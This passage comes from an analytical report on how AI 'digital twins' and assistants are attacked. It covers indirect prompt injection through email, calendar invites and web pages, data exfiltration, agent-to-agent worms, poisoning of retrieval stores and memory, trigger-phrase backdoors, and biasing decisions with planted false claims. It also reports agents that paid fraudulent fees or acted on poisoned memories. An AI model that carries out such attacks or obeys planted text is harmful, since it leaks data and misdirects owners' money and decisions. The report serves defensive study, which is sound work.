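4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used this format for an image, because a browser loads images without a click.
5. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. One approved site was a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

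The attacker also asked the email's "recipient" not to refer to it, which kept the email out of Copilot's citations. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published, and reported no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a real product, though there are no known victims.

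EchoLeak, described as the "first zero-click vulnerability", resembled earlier flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link that the user had to click. In a blog post, Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click, although the employee still had to ask Copilot something.

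A twin could make this attack easier. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers needed the image and the Teams service to get data out. A twin that replies to outsiders can already send them information. The procurement twin also reads each supplier's email when it arrives, so the attacker would not have to guess what its owner might ask.

ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, allowed an email with invisible instructions to make the tool look for sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and then visit a web address that contained them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's security software might not record it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates the fix to early August.

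### Fourteen attacks from an invitation

Calendar invitations are an exposed route for planted instructions because an event can enter a calendar before its owner accepts it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address. In most of the demonstrations, the planted text was the invitation's title, which anyone who opened the calendar could have read.

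A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation is added to the calendar. The user can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding to them. The stricter settings give less protection against a spouse, a boss or a colleague, since they are already known senders. Most of the outsiders who deal with a twin would be too.

The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's main model, which plans the work, passed the question to a separate calendar agent. To contain this kind of attack, Google had allowed only the main model to start other agents and had kept each agent's context private. The attack worked without breaking either restriction. The calendar agent had to report the event titles, so the planted title entered the main model's context. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user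 said something like "thanks". When the user did, the main model started a different agent, such as the one that controls home appliances.

The researchers rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. The impact rating is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. The likelihood rating is the average of six scores, including those for the equipment and expertise the attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. A matrix then combines the two ratings.

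| Risk | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows at home; leaking emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Leaking meeting titles; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; controlling the lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation through the assistant's saved memory |

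Ten of the 14 scenarios are rated high or worse, which is 71%, though the paper gives 73%. The likelihood ratings describe how easy an attack is to attempt and are not measured success rates. The study doesn't demonstrate two of the scenarios. It relies on an earlier blog post for disinformation, and it argues that a worm would follow from the email leak but doesn't build one. The researchers ran the rest on their own accounts, against models from early 2025.

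Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected prompts. Google said that internal testing had validated these measures. The researchers also estimate that a set of defences they propose could bring every risk down to medium or below. This estimate assumes that beating those defences would take a cluster of specialised processors and months of work, and it does not test the measures Google deployed.

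In January 2026, other researchers used instructions in calendar event descriptions to make Gemini leak private meeting details and create deceptive events, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. A calendar entry could still carry an instruction into the model after Google's earlier fixes, though this doesn't show that those fixes failed against the attacks they were built for.

### Web pages, tools and other agents

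Attackers can send an email to a chosen person, but an agent has to find a web page before it can read it. Attackers therefore fill pages with search terms so that the pages rank highly for questions an agent is likely to look up. An attacker who can post a comment or review on a page that the twin will read doesn't need their own site.

Even a trustworthy tool can return text written by an outsider. The accounting system does this when it returns a supplier's delivery note. A shared drive can do the same when it returns a file name, and Nassi and colleagues list file names among the places an attacker can use.

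An attack can also spread from one agent to another. In their mock email application, Greshake and colleagues sent a message that made the assistant read its user's address book and forward the same message to the contacts. Any assistant that read the forwarded message could then do the same. The researchers also made a compromised assistant fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker's server each time the user asked for something, so the attacker could change the instructions without sending another email.

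If twins consult one another, as some vendors and analysts hope, a stranger's text could reach a finance chief's twin in a message from a colleague's twin. The sender would be genuine, and the company's email filters might never check the message. This is an inference from the design, since the spreading attack ran only in a mock application.

### Talking to the twin

A twin is supposed to talk to colleagues, customers or recruiters, any of whom can attempt direct injection. Its operator therefore can't block everyone except a single user, as the operator of a private assistant can.

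A twin's software will usually put an outsider's message under the "user" label, which the instruction hierarchy ranks above all fetched text, including the owner's emails. The model could therefore give a customer's message more weight than something the owner wrote. A developer could label outsiders' messages as tool results instead, but a model trained to disregard requests in tool results might then fail to answer ordinary questions.

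An attacker who chats with a twin also sees each answer immediately and can try a different wording, whereas one who plants text on a web page may never learn whether a model read it. Someone chatting can also spread the attempts over several harmless-looking messages, all of which stay in the context for the rest of the session.

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described real-world examples of prompt injection, including a fake maintenance request meant to make a customer-support bot reveal its configuration (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). A twin's configuration includes its persona text. If the same attack worked on the procurement twin, a dishonest supplier could learn the approval rules and write an invoice that follows them.

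If the twin keeps each person's session separate, an attacker who manipulates a chat changes only what the twin says and does in that chat, unless the twin saves something from it to memory. A planted email, however, can affect what the twin tells its owner or somebody else. A login also helps, because the software can then give the model a record of who is speaking, which would contradict a colleague's claim to be the owner. A public twin that talks to anyone has no such record.

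The owner can also bring an attack into a conversation herself. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website added instructions to text that a visitor copied from it. If the owner pastes that text into a chat with her twin, the instructions arrive as part of her own message.

### What has turned up outside laboratories

Planted text on a live website shows that someone is attempting an attack, but not whether any system followed the instructions. Most of the evidence from outside laboratories shows only that attempts are being made.

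Google published the broadest search for planted instructions in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages each month. Google searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage belonged naturally on its page, and had people review the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the phrase search alone would have been misleading.

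Most of the genuine cases were pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone, or attempts to get particular details into summaries, promote the site's own business, or keep AI agents away. One site did the last by sending agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine, all of which it judged unsophisticated. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

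The security company Forcepoint likewise found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns that spring, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It did find the same injection templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counted 22 techniques in use. These are ways of building an attack, so the count does not measure how many attacks there were. The report also includes what Unit 42 considers the first observed attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

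Payment requests are closer to what a twin with spending power would face. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a live site that posed as documentation for a programming library. Its off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines contained instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, with a card or about 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency). Zscaler gave a test agent browsing and payment tools, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

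A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was shown with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only source. A twin that already has its owner's verified supplier addresses might be harder to fool than one that has to search for them.

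The attacker's wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent had sent it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless records unauthorised payments and financial losses, although Zscaler showed payments only in its sandbox.

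Email is the more important route for most twins, and the evidence for it is newer. On October 7, 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the reader and hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not give the campaign's size, and Barracuda describes the effect on assistants only as possible.

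The email's "From" and "To" fields showed the same mailbox, as if the recipient had written to herself. A twin that trusts messages from its owner's address could take such an email for an instruction from her. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send the money to the attacker.

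Counts of hidden text in email don't reliably measure prompt injection. From February 2026, Microsoft's detector for invisible characters recorded a sharp rise that lasted three months. Microsoft's researchers sampled the messages and found no instructions to an AI assistant. Spammers had inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that keyword filters would miss them. This pattern made up about 96% of what the detector had flagged, ITPro reports.

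*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails containing large amounts of hidden, harmless text between April and July 2026. The text was meant to make security software rate the emails as safe, not to give an assistant orders. Sublime Security, another email security company, saw a few dozen similar cases in a week, including one that hid an entire romance novel. "We did not see it work," its engineer said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*.

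None of these sources documents a confirmed victim of an injection sent to a workplace assistant. That is weak evidence that there have been none, because outside researchers can easily scan the public web but can't search the private mail, shared files and chats that a twin mostly reads. An attack like ShadowLeak could also leave no trace in the victim company's own records.

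## How poisoned records and memories change a twin over time

An instruction planted in a supplier's email normally stops working when the session ends, because the twin starts its next task with a new context. The effect lasts longer if the email, or something the twin wrote because of it, enters a store that later sessions use. A twin can have three such stores: the documents it searches, its memory, and the data used to train its weights.

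### The document store

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned record must meet in a system that answers questions through retrieval. The system must retrieve the record for the attacker's target question, and the record must then change the answer.

Retrieval depends on a similarity score. If *e*(*q*) is the embedding of a question *q* and *e*(*t*) is the embedding of a record *t*, the score is

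*s*(*q*, *t*) = sim(*e*(*q*), *e*(*t*))

where "sim" is often the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which gets closer to 1 as they point in the same direction. The software retrieves the *k* records with the highest scores. For a poisoned record *p* and the attacker's chosen answer *r*, the conditions are:

- **Retrieval:** *s*(*q*, *p*) is higher than the *k*th-highest score among the genuine records.
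- **Generation:** the model answers *r* when it reads *q* with *p* in its context.

The procurement twin retrieved six records for its invoice. If the sixth-closest genuine record scores 0.78, a forged email that scores 0.80 takes its place. The email must also lead the model to the false answer, and a copy of the question would score very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each poisoned text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that leads the model to the false answer.

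With five such texts per question, the systems gave the attacker's answer to 90% of the target questions, and to 97% on a dataset with about 2.7 million genuine texts. The attacker could not read the store or query the model. A large store gives little protection because a poisoned text only has to outrank the few records closest to the question. The texts don't need to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for planted commands may miss them. However, the tests used older models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

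In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up past cases before they act. Their attack uses a trigger, a short phrase that appears both in the poisoned records and in a later request. An optimisation program chooses the phrase so that requests containing it have embeddings that are very similar to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The agent then retrieves the poisoned records when a request contains the trigger, but seldom otherwise.

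In tests, a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure. The poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

An attack that needs a trigger in the request is seriously limited if the owner writes the request. But the procurement twin searches its records using the text of the incoming invoice, which the supplier writes. A dishonest supplier could send the poisoned record in one email and the trigger in a later invoice. Even without a trigger, the supplier knows roughly what the twin will search for, so they can more easily write a poisoned record that it will retrieve.

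### Memory

Poisoning a memory takes more steps than poisoning a stored document. The twin has to write a note, the note has to survive storage, a later session has to recall it, and the recalled note has to affect what the twin does. Unlike a document store, which may keep an email word for word, a memory system often selects and rewrites what it saves.

An outsider can plant a harmful record in an agent's memory just by talking to the agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA on agents that save each request with the reasoning that followed and reuse similar cases as examples. For instance, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up another patient instead. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, which is saved to memory. The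 attacker then sends similar requests with less and less of the explanation, while the saved examples keep the agent reasoning in the same way. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary-looking request with false reasoning attached, which the agent can reuse when someone else asks about the first patient.

Across several agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of other users' later requests about the target led to the false reasoning. As the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and a shopping task.

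MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, which is doubtful for a private assistant. That assumption is more plausible for a twin that answers many colleagues and learns from what they tell it, unless the operator keeps each colleague's notes separate.

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory through a document, without talking to the agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document leads an assistant to save a false note about its user. The note has no visible effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The researchers developed a reusable template and tested it on 700 combinations of a document and a false note. In some tests the model wrote its own notes, while in others a separate program read the conversation and decided what to save.

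The table gives their results for notes meant to change an agent's actions, such as its use of tools. The last two columns cover later tasks on a subject related to the note.

| Model | Model saved the false note | Separate program saved it | Later task recalled it | Agent acted on it once recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
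| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack mainly by refusing to save the note. Once the note was in memory, the model acted on it in 60% of the related tasks, probably because a saved note about the user no longer looks like a request from a stranger's document.

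Pulipaka and colleagues' headline figure of 60–89% is the range in the last column, so it leaves out failures at the earlier stages. With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3.0–66.0% of the related agent tasks, depending on the model. For notes about preferences and beliefs, tested in conversation, the range was 41.0–73.9%. On unrelated subjects, the attack never succeeded more than 5% of the time. That low rate gives the procurement twin little protection, since every invoice from a supplier is related to a note about that supplier.

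An instruction not to save notes from outside content helped some models more than others. With an optimised version, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false notes about preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0%, but an adaptive attack raised the share to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

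*MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks assume a simplified memory and fail when an agent is selective about what it stores. This objection has some force, because the design of the memory system makes a large difference. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting an instruction in one tool result and then giving the agent only ordinary tasks. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, kept some form of the instruction in 61% of runs, while the other four systems kept it in about 98% or more. Graphiti stored full records but returned short facts, so the planted content reached only 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-MEM.

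The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, did what the attacker wanted in 7.8–21.0% of later tasks, depending on which of the five memory systems it used. After another model refined the planted text for each system, the range rose to 9.3–46.3%.

In a separate test with more varied tasks, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then followed even the refined text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, because the planted content competed with more material in memory. With the Memora system, however, the agent still followed it at least once in 45% of runs. A twin with years of notes may therefore be harder to poison than a new one, but it could remain exposed on subjects where it has few notes, such as a supplier the manager has just started using.

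### Memory poisoning in real products

Cisco demonstrated a lasting attack on the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The poisoned memory made the agent give the user insecure guidance in every project and session, even after a restart. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the attack could begin with a routine step in a developer's work. In April 2026, Cisco's Idan Habler explained in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* how one poisoned memory entry could also reach other users and the agent's helper agents. In response, Anthropic removed the capability from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

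Ordinary businesses have tried something similar for marketing, which Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 real companies, in links sent by email. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

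The figures count attempts. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases the behaviour people had reported earlier no longer occurred. But the planted text arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give it the user's authority.

Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant recommends the company behind the button, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions. If the procurement manager's assistant shared its memory with her twin, clicking such a button on a supplier's page could affect which supplier the twin prefers.

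### Fine-tuning

Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the effect does not depend on a search or a saved note. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the amount of training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments with fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

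The study's main attack taught models a fixed response to a rare phrase, and no other training document taught them a different response to it. To change how a twin treats price differences, a supplier's emails would have to compete with real examples of the manager refusing to pay more. The study therefore doesn't show that one supplier could poison her twin, even though a supplier that emails her every working day sends about 250 messages a year.

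The supplier's emails have more influence on what the twin learns to write if the developer trains it to predict the whole mailbox than if it learns to predict only the manager's replies, with incoming mail as input. They also have more influence if her replies quote them. The study undermines the idea that a large amount of clean data makes a few bad documents harmless, but it does not give the number needed to harm a model fine-tuned on one person's mail.

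### How a twin's own replies become evidence

Much of a twin's source material comes from people other than its owner. Even the manager's replies may quote the emails they answer, so a record filed under her name can contain a supplier's words. A performance review describes her from her employer's point of view. Gelfand and colleagues list altered reviews and fabricated meeting transcripts among the ways to poison a twin.

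The twin also adds to this material. Suppose the packaging supplier emails the manager to thank her for agreeing by phone to price differences of up to 6%, which she never did. The email contains no instruction, and the twin's store keeps it like any other email.

1. The supplier's next invoice is for $8,660 against an order for $8,250, a difference of about 5%. The twin finds the false email, but its memory still has the note that permits 2%. It might ask the manager about the conflict, which would end the attack. Or it might treat the newer email as an exception, approve the invoice and reply in her name that the price is within the agreed limit.
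2. The reply goes into her sent mail, which the twin also searches. The twin may also save a new note that she accepts differences of up to 6% from this supplier.
3. When another invoice arrives, the twin finds the supplier's email, its own reply and the new note. The reply now looks like confirmation from the manager.
4. After five such approvals, the false email and the twin's five replies could fill all six places in the search results, leaving no room for the supply contract.

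By this stage, deleting the supplier's email would change little. If the company later fine-tuned the twin on the manager's sent mail, the replies would become training examples of how she decides. An ordinary mistake by the twin could become a precedent in the same way, even without an attacker.

The example is a prediction from how such a twin works, and the closest evidence comes from agents. Yang and colleagues looked at later tasks in which an agent recalled planted content. In 18–40% of those tasks, depending on the memory system, some of that content came from entries written or changed after the original attack. With the refined texts, the range was 37–63%. The benchmark excluded recalled notes from what it saved after each session, so the content spread through the agent's own actions and replies, as it does in the example. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries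 together can look like an established precedent.

But their tests used planted instructions, and a false statement of fact might spread more or less easily. A twin could also avoid much of the problem by labelling its own replies and counting them as evidence of the manager's views only if she had approved them.

### Repairing a poisoned twin

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a suspicious link. This works for a single false note, but less well once the twin has repeated the note elsewhere. The owner also may not realise there is anything to look for.

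A more thorough repair needs source records, which show who wrote each document or note, when it arrived, and what the twin had read when it produced something new. In the procurement example, an administrator who discovered the false email could trace the five replies and the new note back to it and remove all of them. Without source records, the administrator would have to search for similar wording, which could miss copies if the memory system rewrites what it stores.

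Rollback means restoring a saved copy of the twin's stores from before the attack. The administrator needs to know roughly when the attack began, but doesn't have to find every poisoned entry. The twin loses everything legitimate it has learned since that copy was saved. A false note that sits unused for months may be in many of the saved copies.

Rebuilding means recreating the stores from the original emails and documents. This removes errors the twin itself introduced, but a rebuild that reads the whole mailbox would bring back the supplier's email and the twin's replies, so the administrator has to exclude them first. Keeping outside text from entering the twin's lasting records would make all these repairs easier.

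TrendAI's claim that a company cannot reset a compromised twin is mainly about hijacking. It is strongest for theft, because a thief keeps whatever they copied. Whether it holds for poisoning depends on how the company built the twin.

| Type of twin | How to reset it after poisoning | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Remove the false records and everything based on them, then rebuild the search index | The administrator misses a record, or the mailbox supplies it again |
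| Tools, with memory | Clear or roll back the memory, and correct false entries in the connected systems | The twin's earlier approvals remain in those systems and look genuine |
| Fine-tuned | Discard the weights and train the original model again on cleaned data | The cleaned data still contains poisoned examples |

A company can therefore reset all three types of twin, provided it has kept clean source material or can identify what to remove. A fine-tuned twin is the slowest and most expensive to reset because the company must retrain it. The administrator also has to know which emails were bad, which is hard to work out when a poisoned twin behaves normally on most tasks.

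## How a twin's judgement can be biased without a command

An attacker can hijack the procurement twin's actions, for example by making it forward a contract to a stranger. Nobody asked the twin to send anything, and the sent mail contains the evidence. An attacker can also bias the twin's decisions, for example by making it prefer one supplier to another. In that case, the manager did ask the twin to choose, it used only the tools she expected, and either supplier would have been a plausible answer.

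A planted command can bias a twin's decision, for instance by ordering the model to rank one supplier first. A false or slanted statement can also bias it. Training a model to ignore outsiders' orders gives little protection against such statements, because a twin has to consider what suppliers write to compare them.

### The parts of a decision

An attacker can aim at any part of the decision logic. None of the texts in the last column gives an order.

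| Part | In the procurement twin | Planted text that could alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | What is true of each supplier | A claim to hold a quality certificate that the supplier doesn't have |
| Criteria | What counts in the choice, such as price, quality and delivery | A remark that the company now also scores carbon reporting, which only one supplier does |
| Weights | How much each criterion counts | A summary of the manager's priorities with price moved to the top |
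| Thresholds | The points at which the answer changes, such as a minimum quality score | A message recalling that she waives the minimum for trial orders |
| Precedents | Earlier decisions that guide new ones | A forged email thread in which she chose this supplier before |

If the manager wrote her weights into the persona text, a false version of them would conflict with that text. But a twin that infers its owner's decision patterns from past records, as Gelfand and colleagues expect, may have no written weights, so a supplier's confident summary of them could be the clearest statement in its context. A false precedent can also enter through the twin's memory, as with the summary buttons that carried instructions for assistants to remember a company as a trusted source.

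### Two suppliers and one false statement

The numbers in this example are invented. The twin scores two packaging suppliers out of 10 on price (*p*), quality (*q*) and delivery (*d*), where a higher price score means a cheaper offer. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = *w*ₚ*p* + *w*_q*q* + *w*_d*d*

The manager cares most about quality. Her real weights are 0.2 for price, 0.5 for quality and 0.3 for delivery.

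Supplier B sends its quotation with a covering note that thanks the manager for explaining her criteria at a trade fair and lists them as 60% price, 20% quality and 20% delivery. She never said this. The note is in plain sight, and everything B writes about its own boxes is true.

| | Price | Quality | Delivery | Total with her real weights | Total with the false weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
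| Supplier A | 5 | 9 | 8 | **7.9** | 6.4 |
| Supplier B | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | **7.8** |

If the twin accepts the note, it does the arithmetic correctly and recommends B. If the manager asks for its reasons, it can describe the calculation accurately, and she will notice the problem only if she checks the weights.

A smaller lie about the weights would also have worked for B. The ranking reverses once price counts for about 40%, if quality and delivery keep their real proportions to each other. B could also have lied about a fact instead. A false certificate that raised its quality score from 6 to 9 would give it 8.1 under the manager's real weights, just ahead of A.

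A real twin may never write out a sum like this. A model that reads both offers and gives an overall preference still favours some criteria over others, but the manager has no weights to inspect.

### Learning the rules first

An attacker who knows the weights and thresholds a twin uses can choose the smallest lie that works. Gelfand and colleagues call the first step, learning those weights and thresholds, "decision extraction". In their hypothetical finance-chief case, an outsider who has learned how much the company can spend without board approval could send a payment request just below that figure. They add that a compromised AI agent inside the company could ask about the spending limit and meet less suspicion than an external sender.

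Telling the twin to keep its limits secret may not be enough. Suppose it won't state its approval limit but will say whether it could approve a particular amount. An outsider who knows that the limit is below $20,000 can halve the range with each question and find the limit to within $100 in eight questions. Polite explanations can also reveal the rules. If the twin tells a losing bidder that its price was fine but its delivery record was too weak, the bidder learns something about how the manager weighs the two.

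### Praise and commands in job applications

The closest test to the supplier example comes from hiring. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one résumé and measured how far that candidate rose. The sentence was either general praise that added no qualification or an order to treat the candidate as better than all the rest. The table gives the results when all ten candidates had equal experience.

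| Model | Places gained with praise | Rounds in which praise helped | Places gained with a command | Rounds in which the command helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86.2% | 4.1 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 7.4% | 2.4 | 59.7% |

Praise raised a candidate's ranking on DeepSeek-V3.2 as much as a command did, so removing the command and leaving the praise would not have reduced the bias in that model. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o mini. When half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, praise still raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 3.0 places on DeepSeek-V3.2, while a command raised one by 6.5.

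The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. This gives little protection to a twin comparing two or three suppliers, because a dishonest supplier may well be the only one using the trick. But the study used one job description and treated years of experience as the only measure of quality, so the size of the effect could be quite different in purchasing.

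Real applicants seem to prefer false information to commands. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. A manual check of a sample suggested that 86% of detections were correct, so perhaps 280 were false positives. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or other job-related text rather than instructions. Some dated from 2019, when the hidden text was probably aimed at keyword search.

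Zhang and colleagues suggest that false data is well suited to fooling screening systems that sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. An invented skill fits into one of these fields, but a command has no obvious place. *ResumeShield* (2026) repeats this as a finding, but the résumé data record only what applicants tried, not who got an interview.

### Judges and reviewers

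Developers also use language models as judges, which score text against a question. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested what happens when someone copies the question to the start of a passage. Among passages that GPT-4o had rated 2 for relevance, the copied question raised the rating to 3 in 46.0% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. Copying the question never worked on GPT-4o with randomly chosen passages, so it helped fairly relevant text but not irrelevant text. GPT-4o is now old, and current judges may do better. A supplier could try the same thing on a twin by opening its offer with the manager's own list of requirements, as salespeople already do.

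Studies of academic reviewing have produced larger measurements, but they tested commands. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers. They then added an order to review the paper favourably, using a custom font that showed human readers an ordinary copyright notice while software that extracted the text still got the order. The table covers papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

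| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

The results depended heavily on the papers. With GPT-4o mini, scores rose for 96.4% of the low-scoring papers from one conference and 25.8% of those from another. The position of the instruction also mattered. On papers from a single conference, Gemini 3 Flash raised 91.1% of the scores when the instruction came at the end.

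A review can also change while its score stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the scores of only about one in ten low-scoring papers, but made fewer criticisms of 39% of them. Li and colleagues count this as an effect of the attack. Some of it may be chance, because they compared the altered papers with the originals but not with copies that had harmless text in the same place. If the effect is real, it matters for a twin that gives advice, since an owner might check its recommendation and overlook a missing objection.

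An attack is less able to change the outcome when the reviewer is already generous. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), rejected papers scored above the borderline for acceptance before anyone had altered them for the attack, perhaps because their authors had revised them since the rejection.

### Court filings and email summaries

Brazilian courts have dealt with cases of hidden text, although nobody has measured how far it shifted a decision. In May 2026, a labour court in the state of Pará fined two lawyers about $16,000 over a petition containing white text that instructed any AI system to contest it only superficially and not challenge its documents. The court's AI assistant flagged the text, and the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings, according to Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). The lawyers' client would have won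 anyway because the other side never responded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The bar association later lifted one lawyer's suspension after a technical check did not confirm that she had touched the electronic file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

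Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) raises the possibility that the prompt injection was meant for the opposing lawyer's AI tool, since that lawyer has to contest the petition. A lawyer's twin would be exposed in the same way because it would have to read whatever the opponent filed.

In another Brazilian case, a lawyer suing a bank filed an appeal with a hidden request on all 20 pages for any summary to favour his side. The bank's lawyers found it, according to Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026). The lawyer who filed the appeal called the hidden text an accidental technical residue, and the judge fined him.

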